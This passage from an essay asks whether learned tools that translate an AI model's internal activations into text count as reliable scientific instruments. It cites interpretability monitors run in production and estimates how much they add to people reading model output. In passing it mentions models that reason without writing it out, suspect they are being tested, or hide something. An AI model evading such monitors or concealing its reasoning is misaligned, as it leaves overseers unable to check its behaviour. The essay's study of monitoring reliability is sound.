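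According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), as of 3 December Anthropic's interpretability team had found it hard to explain a network's mechanisms completely, but turning internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also sees a growing need for these tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading what the models write.

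This cautious assessment fits the evidence. How much such a monitor adds depends on how many problems it catches that other checks miss. Suppose people catch 70% of problems by reading a model's output, and an internal monitor catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 88%. If the monitor mostly reconstructs the text and catches only problems the readers already caught, the total stays at 70%.

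### Whether a learned model can be an instrument

A reader is an instrument under the broad definition used here, but some philosophers doubt that this settles how to judge it. Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that deep learning resembles both scientific instruments and human experts, but that the reasons for trusting either do not fully explain why scientists may rely on deep learning. People can usually explain how a thermometer works, and they can ask an expert for her reasons. They understand much less about how a trained network reaches its output, and any reasons it gives are further output that may not reflect what happened inside it. This problem is especially awkward for readers, because people use them to understand a model that is just as opaque.

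In 2020, Sandra Mitchell compared machine learning with nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which helps biologists work out the structure of proteins. She asked whether the norms for judging that instrument could also apply to learning algorithms. There is a good case that they can. Anatomists learned a great deal from the Golgi stain without knowing how it worked, and researchers can test a tool that reads an AI system's activity on planted facts without understanding the tool's weights. Duede's argument is still a reason to demand more of these tests, since there is little theory to predict which errors will occur when conditions change.

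A learned reader also makes much of the inference that a user would otherwise make. A driver decides for herself what the needle on a fuel gauge means, but a reader may report directly that a model suspects it is being tested, without showing the user a plain reading she could interpret differently. The software behind the black hole image made inferences too, but its users could state many of its assumptions and vary them. A reader's assumptions are spread across billions of weights, so researchers have to look for them indirectly, for example by giving it activations from a target model that never learned the facts in question.

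A device that does the inference itself is still an instrument, but this affects what a test of it can establish. A reader can only be called reliable for a stated kind of question, and people value these readers because they can ask them almost anything. A reader that correctly identifies a text's language 90% of the time might be a good instrument for that purpose, but an auditor would learn very little from that record about whether to believe its report that a model is hiding something.
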